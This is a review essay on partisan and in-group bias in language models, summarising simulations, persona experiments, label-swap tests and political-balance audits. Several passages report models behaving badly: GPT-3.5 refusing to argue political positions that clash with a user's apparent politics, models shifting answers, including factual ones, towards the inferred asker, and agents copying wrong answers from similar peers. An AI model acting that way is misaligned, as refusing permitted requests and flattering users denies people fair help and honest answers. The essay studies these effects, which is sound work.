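Prejudice may form even without group labels. In *The Emergence of “Us and Them” in 80 Lines of Code*, Gray, Rand and colleagues (2014) simulated a population of identical individuals in which each pair had a score for how much they liked each other. Individuals liked those who liked them (reciprocity) and adopted their friends' opinions of others (transitivity), so if A and B were friends and A disliked C, B came to dislike C too.

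Reciprocity alone produced pairs of friends and pairs of enemies. Adding transitivity produced whole groups whose members cooperated with each other and cheated outsiders. Belonging to a group also raised individuals' payoffs, so they had no incentive to leave. Unlike in the hiring game, the individuals' behaviour created the groups. This suggests that agents that share opinions about one another could divide into groups even if a developer removed every label.

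Labels matter more when agents use them to judge strangers. In the simulation by Montrey and Shultz, players kept one record for a whole outgroup, and favouritism shrank as the number of groups or the gains from cooperation rose. With many groups, each player had few neighbours who shared a label, so one cheat damaged relations with fewer people.

Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied when the camps that form in a population will match an arbitrary label. Each of their 100 simulated agents holds opinions on a set of yes-or-no questions and tracks how much it trusts every other agent. When an agent hears another's answer, it trusts that agent more if they agree and less if they disagree. It also moves its opinions towards those of agents it trusts and away from those of agents it distrusts.

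The researchers then labelled every agent A or B and made some of them prejudiced:

perceived agreement = real agreement + b, if the speaker has the same label

perceived agreement = real agreement − b, if the speaker has the other label

Suppose an agent mildly disagrees with a statement, at −0.3, and b is 0.5. Coming from its own group, the statement registers as +0.2, which counts as agreement and builds trust. The same statement from the other group registers as −0.8 and destroys it. The outcome for the population depends on how strong the prejudice is and how many agents share it:

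| Prejudice in the population | What happens |
|---|---|
| Absent or very rare | Two hostile camps form, unrelated to the labels |
| Common, in favour of the agent's own label | The camps follow the labels, and so do opinions |
| Strong, but many agents unprejudiced | Trust follows the labels, but opinions do not |
| Common, in favour of the other label | Agents distrust their own group, and no consistent camps form |

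In one example of the second outcome, every agent had a b of 0.5, and the alignment between opinions and labels reached 0.60 out of a maximum of 1. In an example of the third, half the agents had a b of 1, and the alignment was only 0.03 even after a million interactions in each direction between every pair. Caticha and colleagues therefore argue that testing agents one at a time can reveal a prejudice but not its effect on a population.

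The researchers built the prejudice into the agents by hand, so the word "emergent" in their title fits only its effect on the whole population. Hostile camps did emerge from the learning rule, but agents without prejudice ignored the labels.

Caticha and colleagues also checked whether a language model's opinions and trust change as their rule predicts. Its opinions moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86.0% of 712. These tests involved one model at a time and no group labels. They leave it to future work to test whether the same camps form in populations of language models.

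## Models told that they belong to a party, nation or faith

The groups in the point-sharing and hiring games meant nothing outside the experiments, whereas parties, nations and religions have histories. Language models are trained on a lot of text about what members of parties, nations and religions believe and whom they dislike. Researchers draw on what models learn from this text by giving a model a persona and asking it to rate opinions, judge someone's feelings, divide money or choose whom to believe.

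Several of these studies also compare the model's answers with those of real people, because the model may only be role-playing the identity it was given.

### Agreeing with one party and rejecting the other

*Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 12 political statements. Six expressed Republican values, for example that abortion should be illegal unless the woman's life is in danger. The other six expressed Democratic values, for example that corporations need environmental regulation. GPT-4o rated each statement 100 times, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

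| Identity in the prompt | Agreement with Republican statements | Agreement with Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 |

The researchers calculate two scores from these averages:

Ingroup bias = agreement with the model's own party's statements − agreement with them when it has no identity

Outgroup bias = agreement with the other party's statements − agreement with them when it has no identity

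When told it is a Republican, GPT-4o scores 2.43 for ingroup bias (0.90 − (−1.53)) and −2.97 for outgroup bias (−0.54 − 2.43). When told it is a Democrat, it scores 0.41 for ingroup bias and about −1.0 for outgroup bias. Dong and colleagues conclude that outgroup bias is at least as strong as ingroup favouritism.

The evidence that it is stronger is weak, because the scores started at different distances from the ends of the scale. GPT-4o already agreed so much with the Democratic statements that its score could rise by at most 0.57, while its agreement with the Republican statements could fall by 1.47. It moved about 70% of the available distance on both sets of statements when told it was a Democrat, and about 55% on both when told it was a Republican.

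These scores also measure opinions rather than treatment of people. A Republican persona that opposes legal marijuana rejects a view common among Democrats without derogating Democrats themselves. The Republican prompt named the party and added a belief in fewer government services, and the Democratic prompt did the same with a belief in more. When the researchers used only the party name or only the belief, the pattern remained but was much smaller.

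When given no identity, GPT-4o agreed with the Democratic statements by 3.96 points more than with the Republican ones. Dong and colleagues propose correcting this lean by having the model take the perspective of the side it agrees with less. When told that it was a Republican, GPT-4o favoured the Republican statements by 1.44 points, so the lean shrank by almost two thirds but also reversed. The Republican persona's answers varied widely around their averages, which suggests that it strongly supported some statements and strongly opposed others. A user who wanted balanced answers would get partisan ones that partly cancel out.

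An earlier study, *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024), gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, an individualist persona in English, French and German and a collectivist one in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On average, ChatGPT's agreement with the opposing outlook fell three times as much as its agreement with the persona's own outlook rose. But the individualist persona was described as giving "extremely more importance" to individualism, which is close to an instruction to reject collectivism.

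### Conservative and liberal personas

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, added political personas to the "We are" and "They are" test that Hu and colleagues had used. They told five models to consider themselves conservative or liberal, then had GPT-4.1 score the sentences from 0 to 100 for ingroup solidarity and outgroup hostility. The table gives the hostility scores for four of the models:

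| Model | No persona | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok 3 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

Liberal and conservative personas both made the models more hostile, but the conservative persona had the larger effect. Liberal personas tended to be warmer about their own group than conservative ones, most clearly in Llama 3.1 (92.2 against 76.3), but DeepSeek and Grok showed little difference. In a separate test of OLMoE, a small open model, the conservative persona was warmer (41.5 against 20.0).

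Part of the rise in hostility probably comes from a change of subject. Without a persona, the words most closely associated with "they" included "lovely", "beautiful" and "dancing". With either political persona, they included "hypocritical". Prama and colleagues also measured how differently the models used "they" under each prompt, and found a distance of 0.13 between the two personas and almost 0.6 between each persona and the version with none. Assigning a political persona therefore changed the language far more than the choice between liberal and conservative did. Naming the opposing party in the prompt raised hostility further, by 9.1% on average for liberal personas and 7.7% for conservative ones.

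The difference between the personas is less certain than the increase they share. GPT-4.1's scores differed from human scores by 12.6 points on average, which is more than the gap between the personas for every model in the table except GPT-4.1. Averaging over many sentences removes random errors, but not a consistent tendency to judge conservative language more harshly. Having people score a sample from each persona separately would show whether GPT-4.1 has that tendency.

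### Predicting how strongly other people feel

People often respond less to the suffering of outsiders. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) tests language models for a similar gap. The model plays one person, the perceiver, who reads about something that happened to another, the experiencer, and predicts how strongly the experiencer felt a given emotion, from 0 to 100. For example, a model playing a white person might judge how sad a Black person felt after a series of job rejections. The researchers change either person's identity and keep the story the same.

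They used 6,050 short accounts that people had written about their own lives, and paired identities from 21 nationalities, five religions and four racial or ethnic groups. They averaged the predictions for each pair over all the accounts and converted the averages to standard deviations from the overall mean. Then

empathy gap = average for pairs from the same group − average for pairs from different groups

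A positive gap means that the model predicts stronger feelings in members of its own group:

| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 | 2.40 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

Chance could explain the religion scores of Mistral and the larger Llama, but not the other ten results.

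These numbers are in standard deviations of the pair averages, not points on the 0 to 100 scale. If the standard deviation for the nationality pairs were one point, a gap of 2.40 would be only 2.4 points out of 100. The highest possible score also depends on how many of the pairs belong to the same group. By my calculation from the number of identities, it is about 2.3 for race, 4.8 for nationality and 2.7 for religion. Llama 3.1 8B scores highest on nationality, but that score is only half of the maximum, compared with almost three quarters for race and religion.

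The results also depend on the wording of the persona. One prompt that told the models more firmly to stay in character raised the nationality gap from 2.40 to 3.78 in the smaller Llama. In the larger Llama, it removed the nationality gap and produced a religion gap of −1.20, so the model predicted weaker feelings in people of its assigned faith. The evidence that language models in general show this gap therefore comes mainly from the three small models. Predicting strong feelings is also only an indirect sign of empathy, because a model could predict that someone is very sad without treating that person any better.

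### Sharing money across party lines

Political scientists have measured partisan favouritism by having people play games for real money. In the dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. In the trust game, the money given is tripled before it reaches the recipient, who then decides how much to send back. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares the original participants with language models that played both games as Democrats and Republicans.

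They used base models, arguing that post-training replaces the many voices in the training text with a single helpful one. A base model first answered open-ended interview questions as an invented American, which produced a long life story. The researchers matched these characters to the human participants by age, income, party and other traits. They also told the model what year it was and filtered out inconsistent answers. The table shows how much more money players gave to their own party than to the other, using Mistral Small for the simulation:

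| Game and year | Democrats, human | Democrats, simulated | Republicans, human | Republicans, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator, 2014 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Dictator, 2019 | 2.46 | 2.16 | 2.33 | 2.60 |
| Trust, 2015 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| Trust, 2019 | 2.11 | 1.49 | 1.76 | 2.00 |

The simulated gaps are close to the human ones and do not consistently exceed them. Much of this accuracy comes from the year and the consistency filter. Without them, the average gap in the dictator games was only 0.33 for 2014 and 1.14 for 2019, about half the human figures. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the original experiments, so unpublished results would be a stricter test.

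The gap among human participants was much larger in 2019 than in 2014, and the political scientists who ran the later study suggested that Americans had become more partisan. Moon and colleagues simulated every combination of year, instructions and participant pool. Changing to the 2019 instructions, which ended with a reminder in bold of the other player's party, widened the gap by 1.18. Changing the year widened it by 0.40, and changing the pool made almost no difference. These results are a good reason to test whether the wording had the same effect on people, though they don't prove that it did. They also show that a simulated partisan's favouritism depends heavily on how prominently the prompt mentions party.

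### Trusting a wrong answer from one's own side

A shared identity can also affect which answers a model accepts as true. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three agents. One agent answers a multiple-choice question alone, then sees two peers' answers and chooses again. One peer has a persona similar to the agent's, and the other has a different one. For example, a software engineer might see answers from a data scientist and an artist. The groups are therefore based on similarity between personas, not on party or religion.

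When both peers are wrong, the researchers calculate what they call the Tribe Coefficient:

Tribe Coefficient = % of trials in which the agent adopts the similar peer's error − % in which it adopts the other peer's error

They count only questions that the agent first answered correctly by itself. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard academic questions, GPT-4o's coefficient rose from 4.3 when the two peers were almost equally similar to it to 20.8 when they differed most. The next table shows accuracy on the same questions at that largest difference:

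| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

A correct answer from the dissimilar peer helped Qwen, barely helped GPT-4o and did not help DeepSeek. When the peers were almost equally similar to GPT-4o, which one was right made little difference (71.9% against 72.9%).

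The effect is smaller without a competing answer. When GPT-4o heard from only one peer, it adopted that peer's wrong answer 38.3% of the time if the peer was similar and 30.8% if the peer was dissimilar. Most of these errors came from a tendency to follow any peer, similar or not. Lei and colleagues also found more favouritism in academic subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate, and suggest that it relies on identity when a question is hard. But an agent that is confident in its answer seldom adopts any peer's error, so favouritism has few chances to appear on easy questions.

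Similarity may also be a sensible guide to expertise. For example, a software engineer has some reason to trust a data scientist over an artist on a question about computing. The researchers used many personas, which should reduce this problem, but each persona still describes what someone knows as well as who they are.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* avoids the problem by using labels that say nothing about an individual's knowledge of the subject. In each trial, seven peers gave the same wrong answer. The 12 open models learned that these peers belonged to their own group or to another, divided by an arbitrary colour, by model family, or into AI systems and humans. The table compares the average results with a 1990 experiment on people by Dominic Abrams and colleagues:

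| Who gave the wrong answer | Models that adopted it | People who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group label | 13.3% | 32% |
| Own group | 16.7% | 58% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 8% |

The models moved in the same directions as people, but their own group influenced them much less. They also treated humans differently from other outgroups. A human majority persuaded them 11.8% of the time, which was not detectably different from the rate for an unlabelled majority, while a majority from another model family persuaded them only 6.9% of the time. Post-training may teach models to defer to people. Models may also assume that unlabelled participants are human, in which case the label adds no information.

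Resisting the outgroup was useful here because the majority was always wrong. The results from *Truth or Tribe* suggest that models may also ignore outsiders who are right. A further test added one peer who gave the correct answer. In Asch's experiments with people, such an ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When a model's own group was wrong, an ally from that group made no difference, and an ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%.

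Both studies normally required models to answer immediately. When the models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* reasoned in writing first, they followed a majority only 6.7% of the time when it was unlabelled, 8.1% when it was their own group and 5.6% when it was the other group. Neither labelled rate differed reliably from the unlabelled one. Many current models reason before they answer, so they may show less of this bias than these tests suggest.

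Lei and colleagues also tried an identity-blind instruction, which told the agent to keep its persona but judge answers only on factual correctness, whatever background it shared with a peer. In GPT-4o, this reduced the Tribe Coefficient more than either of two longer procedures did. One made the agent argue for and against each answer, and the other made it imagine the views of a logician and a sceptic. A lower coefficient doesn't guarantee better answers, because it would also fall if the agent copied errors from both peers equally. Hiding the peers' personas brought the coefficient close to zero, and is the simpler remedy when the agent doesn't need to know who is speaking.

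### Bias or imitation?

A persona prompt tells a model to imitate a member of a group, so favouritism in its answers might mean that it did what was asked. The harder question is whether the imitation is accurate. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model that answers as a group's members would from one that answers as outsiders imagine they would. The two are easy to confuse on ordinary opinion questions, because outsiders often know what a typical Republican or Democrat thinks. The study therefore used questions on which partisans are known to misjudge each other.

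They began with a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, in which Americans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The gap in the table is how much better Democrats rated Democrats than Republicans rated them. Cohen's *d* divides that gap by the standard deviation of the answers, so it rises when people in the same party answer more alike.

| Source of the answers | Gap | Cohen's *d* |
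|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 2.21 |
| Mistral Small, short "You are" persona | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Mistral Small, long life story | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, long life story | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o, agent with expert summaries of a life story | 1.26 | 3.63 |

The short persona produced far less hostility than real partisans show, and long life stories brought the base models closer to the human level. GPT-4o's gap was also smaller than the human one, but its *d* was much larger because its simulated partisans varied far less within each party than real ones do. Dividing the gap by *d* gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for people.

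The models were worse at reproducing what partisans think their opponents believe. People tend to overestimate how negatively the other party sees them. Llama 3.1 70B with a short persona got the direction of this error wrong for both parties, and the GPT-4o agents got it wrong for one. One version of Qwen 2.5 72B exaggerated the error, with a gap of 4.50 for Republicans compared with 1.18 in people. A model can therefore reproduce a party's opinions without reproducing how its members see their opponents.

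Personas can also exaggerate differences in behaviour. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had six models write characters of different genders, races and political ideologies, then decide as those characters whether, for example, to join a protest or share a negative article about an opposing candidate. The differences between groups usually went in the same direction as in published studies of people but were much larger. The method may have added to the exaggeration, because the models also wrote how each character would probably behave in the situation, so a stereotype could enter the description before the character made any decision.

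In the AI and model-family tests in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the models kept their real identities and still gave more weight to AI peers than to human ones, which imitating partisans cannot explain. But they may still have been imitating people more generally, because they could have learned this preference from descriptions of how people treat their own group.

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, looked for the parts of a persona that cause exaggeration. They turned respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, into personas. The full version included lines such as "You love Democrats" and "You hate Donald Trump", the person's party, and their vote in 2020. The researchers then removed these statements in stages, leaving in ideology, demographics and the issues the person cared about. The table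 shows the results for GPT-4o mini, and the other three models behaved similarly:

| Statements removed | Gap in warmth towards the two parties | Gap in traits and in willingness to follow people online |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 15 points above the survey, out of 100 | Near the maximum |
| Loves and hates | Matches the survey | Unchanged |
| Loves, hates and party | Below the survey | Smaller |
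| Loves, hates, party and vote | Below the survey | Smaller still |

Removing the markers of hostility corrected the personas' stated feelings but not the traits they attributed to the other party. Democratic personas still almost always described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican personas described Democrats the same way. The survey has no matching questions about traits, but real partisans are probably less unanimous.

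The feelings were exaggerated because a respondent who rated a politician at 10 or below out of 100 became a persona that "hates" that politician, which turned a survey answer into a standing instruction. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that this is a general problem, because a survey records opinions even on questions a person rarely thinks about, and a persona makes every opinion equally prominent.

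The same statements also affected which agents linked to each other when 500 of them used a simulated version of Twitter. Agents with full personas formed almost no links across party lines. Removing the loves and hates had little effect, but removing party identity as well produced many more such links. Deleting the statements only from the agents' public profiles barely changed the network, so what an agent's own prompt contained mattered more than what the agent could read about others.

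Political division stayed the same when the researchers also told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. As the researchers removed the political statements, the agents began to divide over soccer instead, though never as sharply as they had over party.

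## Tests that change only the political party

When a model is told to act as a partisan, researchers can't easily tell whether it is biased or just imitating partisans. A label-swap test avoids this problem by assigning the model no identity and changing only the party named in the text it judges.

### How a label-swap test works

Suppose a newspaper uses a model to score letters from readers. A researcher could send it these two requests:

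- Score this letter from 1 to 10 for how well it argues its case. The writer is a **Democratic** councillor. "We should spend the town's surplus on the library roof, because the leak has already ruined 300 books."
- Score this letter from 1 to 10 for how well it argues its case. The writer is a **Republican** councillor. "We should spend the town's surplus on the library roof, because the leak has already ruined 300 books."

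If the Democrat's letter gets 7 and the Republican's gets 5, the gap must come from the party name or from chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the gap persists across many letters and repeated requests. The researcher can also send the letter without naming a party. A score of 7 would mean the model is marking Republicans down, and a score of 5 would mean it is marking Democrats up.

The test measures how much the party's name changes the score, but it doesn't show why. Models have learned to connect each party with certain policies, places and kinds of people, and any of these associations could affect the score. They shouldn't matter when a model scores a letter about a roof, but the speaker's party is a clue to the meaning of an ambiguous remark about immigration.

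Researchers can also easily change more than the label by accident. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with the same work history, education and skills. The models' average salary estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the men. But the versions also differed in descriptive wording, such as "technical" for a man and "understanding" for a woman. In a smaller test with the same wording in both versions, the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only some cases. In those cases, they explained about a third to three fifths of the gap.

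### Leaning left is not the same as favouring Democrats

Most research on political bias in models measures their positions on issues. According to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 models, and most came out left of centre. Such results don't show how the models treat members of each party. A model could support higher taxes on the wealthy and still give both councillors a 7, or refuse to take sides on taxes and still mark the Republican down.

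A model's measured position also depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared models' answers to survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of questions on which the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, it fell to about 15%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the answers barely changed. A test of issue positions therefore partly measures how a model adapts to the asker, which makes it an even weaker guide to how the model treats other people.

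Voting advice can combine policy leanings with bias for or against parties' members. Popular chatbots tended to favour certain Danish parties when researchers asked whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). A chatbot may recommend a party because its answers on policy match the party's positions, without treating members of other parties any worse.

### The same statement under different party names

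The clearest label-swap test copies an experiment on people. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) asked ten people to label 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. They randomly added a party's name to each statement or left it without one. The coders gave more positive labels to statements with the Greens' name and more negative labels to those with the name of the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two mainstream parties made no difference.

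Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to two OpenAI models and two Llama models. Each model saw every statement under every party name. The percentages in the table follow from the regression results for the four models together:

| Party named | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 26% | 33% |
| Greens | 56% | 23% | 22% |
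| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 49% | 25% | 27% |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 40% | 26% | 35% |
| Freedom Party (far right) | 26% | 24% | 50% |

These averages include many statements so clear that no party name would change their label. The effect is larger for a typical statement. An earlier version, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), estimated that naming the Greens raised the chance of a positive label by 22 percentage points when people did the labelling and by about 46 when the models did.

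The models also relied on party names more rigidly than the human coders did. When the researchers added the Social Democrats' name to statements that GPT-4o had labelled neutral, it changed 18% of them to positive and none to negative. The human coders changed a similar share, but in both directions.

Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect, but it disappeared when the researchers used 200 statements on less divisive subjects. This suggests that the models rely on a party's name when they clearly associate the party with a position.

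The models were labelling what a statement meant, not rating how good it was, so these results don't show that they are unfair to the Freedom Party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." This probably means helping immigrants if the Greens say it and keeping them out if the Freedom Party does, so using the name could make the label more accurate. But if a researcher used the labels to measure how far apart the parties are, the parties would look further apart than their words justify, because the labels would partly reflect the model's existing associations with each party. The simplest remedy is to remove the names before giving the model the text.

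### Support for the speaker

Asking whether a model supports a statement comes closer to measuring favouritism. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,075 social media posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. Pedro Sánchez leads the centre-left government, Alberto Núñez Feijóo the conservative opposition and Santiago Abascal the radical-right party Vox. The researchers removed identifying names from the posts, then showed each post under each leader's name in turn and with no name. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, judged the posts while playing 791 invented people, described by their values but not their politics.

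On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), naming Sánchez or Feijóo lowered the average judgement by 0.10, and naming Abascal lowered it by 0.19. The drop for Abascal equals about one judgement in five moving down a step, for example from support to neutral. Personas that placed themselves on the left penalised Sánchez least, and those on the right penalised Feijóo least.

The larger penalty for Abascal could be the model's own prejudice or an accurate imitation of Spanish voters. Left, centre and right personas all ranked the leaders in the same order as the matching groups in 48 opinion surveys, which suggests imitation. Repeating the test without personas would help settle the question. Some of the swaps were implausible, since a post written on behalf of the government can only come from Sánchez. A simple keyword check flagged 46% of the posts as a poor fit for at least one of the names.

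Yeste and colleagues also cite a much larger audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, with 1.9 billion data points in which only the name varied. It found that models penalised right-wing politicians and favoured left-wing ones.

A party's name has little effect on more recent models when they only have to report what the party thinks. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages on the positions of German and Dutch parties, then asked about those positions. Replacing the real names with labels such as "Party A" mostly made little difference.

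The main exception was that the models toned down strong language, especially that of the far-right AfD in Germany. They did this less when the party's name was hidden, most clearly in GPT-5.4. Toning down the language makes the AfD sound more moderate but also misrepresents its message, so it is unclear whether this helps or hurts the party. The measurement is also uncertain, because the AI judges that scored the answers agreed less about softened language than about other signs of partiality.

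### When the user names a party

A model can also treat its users differently according to their politics. In 2024, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested this on GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation began with a short biography of an invented user, followed by a request that the model sometimes refused. The table shows how often it refused to argue for a political position or propose a policy:

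| Position requested | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal | 68% | 40% |

The model mostly refused requests that clashed with the user's politics, whichever side the user was on. This is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, rather than bias toward one party. The user's politics made no detectable difference to how the model handled requests for dangerous or illegal information.

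The researchers then replaced the political biographies with ones about fans of American football teams. They measured whether the model's refusals for each team's fans looked more like its refusals for conservatives or for liberals. For teams with more Republican fans, the refusals tended to look more like those for conservatives. The correlation was 0.42, so the fans' politics accounted for about 18% of the variation between teams.

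The finding in the title, that fans of the Los Angeles Chargers were refused more often, is weaker. One of the league's 32 teams will have the highest refusal rate even if the team makes no difference. ChatGPT also wrote only five biographies for each team, and these differed in more than the team they mentioned. Refusals of requests for forbidden information differed significantly even between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group.

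GPT-3.5 is now outdated, but later studies found related effects. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adapted its answers to political views it inferred from a user's saved statements. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found that even answers to factual questions could shift towards conservative views for older users and liberal views for younger ones.

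### What a bias rate above 91% means

*Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of the AI security company Enkrypt AI, tested six models on political bias. Each prompt contained two sentences that linked the same trait or action to different parties or leaders, from the United States or India, and the model had to say which sentence was more plausible. Across 5,280 responses, the study reported bias rates above 91% for all six models.

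The researchers asked each question three times and counted the result as biased unless the model refused at least once to choose between the sentences. The bias rate therefore measures how often models agreed to choose, not whether they preferred a party. A model that chose at random every time would score 100%, and so would a model that always favoured Republicans.

The same scoring explains two other results. Half the prompts were positive and half negative, so any model that answered all of them would produce an even split between positive and negative associations. Kumar and colleagues treat this split, which they found in several models, as a sign of systematic bias. They also report more bias with ordinary traits than with extreme accusations, such as rigging an election, but only because the models refused the ordinary questions less often.

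The direction of the choices is better evidence. When the models linked a positive trait to an American party, they chose the Democrats 600 times and the Republicans 48 times. For negative traits, they chose the Republicans 580 times and the Democrats 43 times. Both splits are about 93% to 7%, whereas random choices would split about evenly.

Tests that make a model choose the more plausible of two sentences do not show how strong its preference is, because a model that rates one sentence only slightly higher could still choose it every time. Adding the option "equally plausible" would separate weak preferences from strong ones.

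Some choices may also have a factual basis. The Republican leaders were Donald Trump, Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, and the traits included "multiple legal indictments" and political scandals. Choosing Trump for indictments or Nixon for a scandal is not prejudice. This explanation is much weaker for a vague quality such as administrative prowess, and it cannot apply to invented crimes.

Comparisons between leaders also involve differences between the people, not just their parties. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) examined which candidates the models associated with various adjectives. When Joe Biden was not among the candidates, his share of "compassionate" went almost entirely to his fellow Democrat Kamala Harris, but most of his share of "competent" and "trustworthy" went to Trump. Party preference alone would not produce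 that result.

### Hiring, moderation and translation

Label-swap tests are most useful for decisions that affect people, but tests of models for party bias in hiring or grading are hard to find. Keita and colleagues varied gender and race, and none of the nine earlier hiring studies in their comparison varied party. Economists have studied party bias in hiring by people, for example in *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring* (Abel, Robbett and Stone, 2025). A simple test for models could use two copies of a CV that differ only in whether the applicant was treasurer of the College Democrats or the College Republicans. Without such tests, we can't tell whether the preferences in Kumar's forced choices would affect who gets a job.

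There is some evidence on content moderation, but it comes from models given political personas. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), one model detected 65% of hate speech against Democrats with a left-wing persona and 49% with a right-wing one. For hate speech against Republicans, it detected 56% with the left-wing persona and 68% with the right-wing one. A moderation system with a partisan persona could therefore be better at detecting hate speech against its own side, but these results do not show how a model without a persona would behave.

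*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) summarises Lerner and Yvon's (2025) finding that models translated European Parliament speeches from the traditional left and right better than those from the radical left, far right or Greens. The speeches differed, so the gap could be due to unusual vocabulary rather than party.

### Tests of balance on political issues

In June 2026, the Washington Post gave the models behind AI chatbots more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

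According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Even Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as "anti-woke", gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones.

Anthropic objected that people do not normally use its products this way and that Claude usually has more room for context. The 30-word limit may well have made some answers more one-sided by forcing models to leave something out, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini usually fitted both sides in. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results, although the Post had asked each question five times and found the balance of arguments fairly stable.

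The questions came from Sean Westwood's laboratory at Dartmouth College and researchers at Stanford University, who had instead allowed longer answers and asked 10,000 Americans whether the answers seemed slanted. This shows how the public sees a model, but people may also call a true statement slanted if they associate it with one party. Participants preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views.

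Anthropic and OpenAI have also published evaluations. Anthropic pairs requests from opposite sides, such as essays for and against the same policy, and compares how fully the model responds to each. OpenAI asks about the same topic in wording that ranges from liberal to conservative. Both methods are closer to a label-swap test than a political quiz is. But essays on opposite sides need different arguments, so comparing their quality takes more judgement than comparing two scores for the same letter.

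None of these tests measures how a model treats members of a party. GPT-5.5 might give one-sided answers about the death penalty and still score a Republican's letter fairly.

### What neutrality requires

The case for treating parties equally is strongest when a model provides a service. A Republican who asks for help with a speech should get the same quality of help as a Democrat, whichever party has the better policies. Equal treatment also limits the political influence of the companies that build the models. Trump signed an executive order calling for AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that the company would try to make ChatGPT's default version as neutral as possible.

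Treating both parties equally can produce different results for each. Suppose that politicians from one party make four false claims in a debate and those from the other make two. An accurate fact-checking model would flag twice as many claims from the first party. A model required to flag the same number from each would have to miss false claims or flag true ones. A better test would compare the model's error rates for each party, including how often it flags true claims.

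That only works where people can agree on the facts. Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers, told the Post that most political questions require people to combine facts with their own values. Presenting several views seems a reasonable default for those questions, and the survey suggests people like it.

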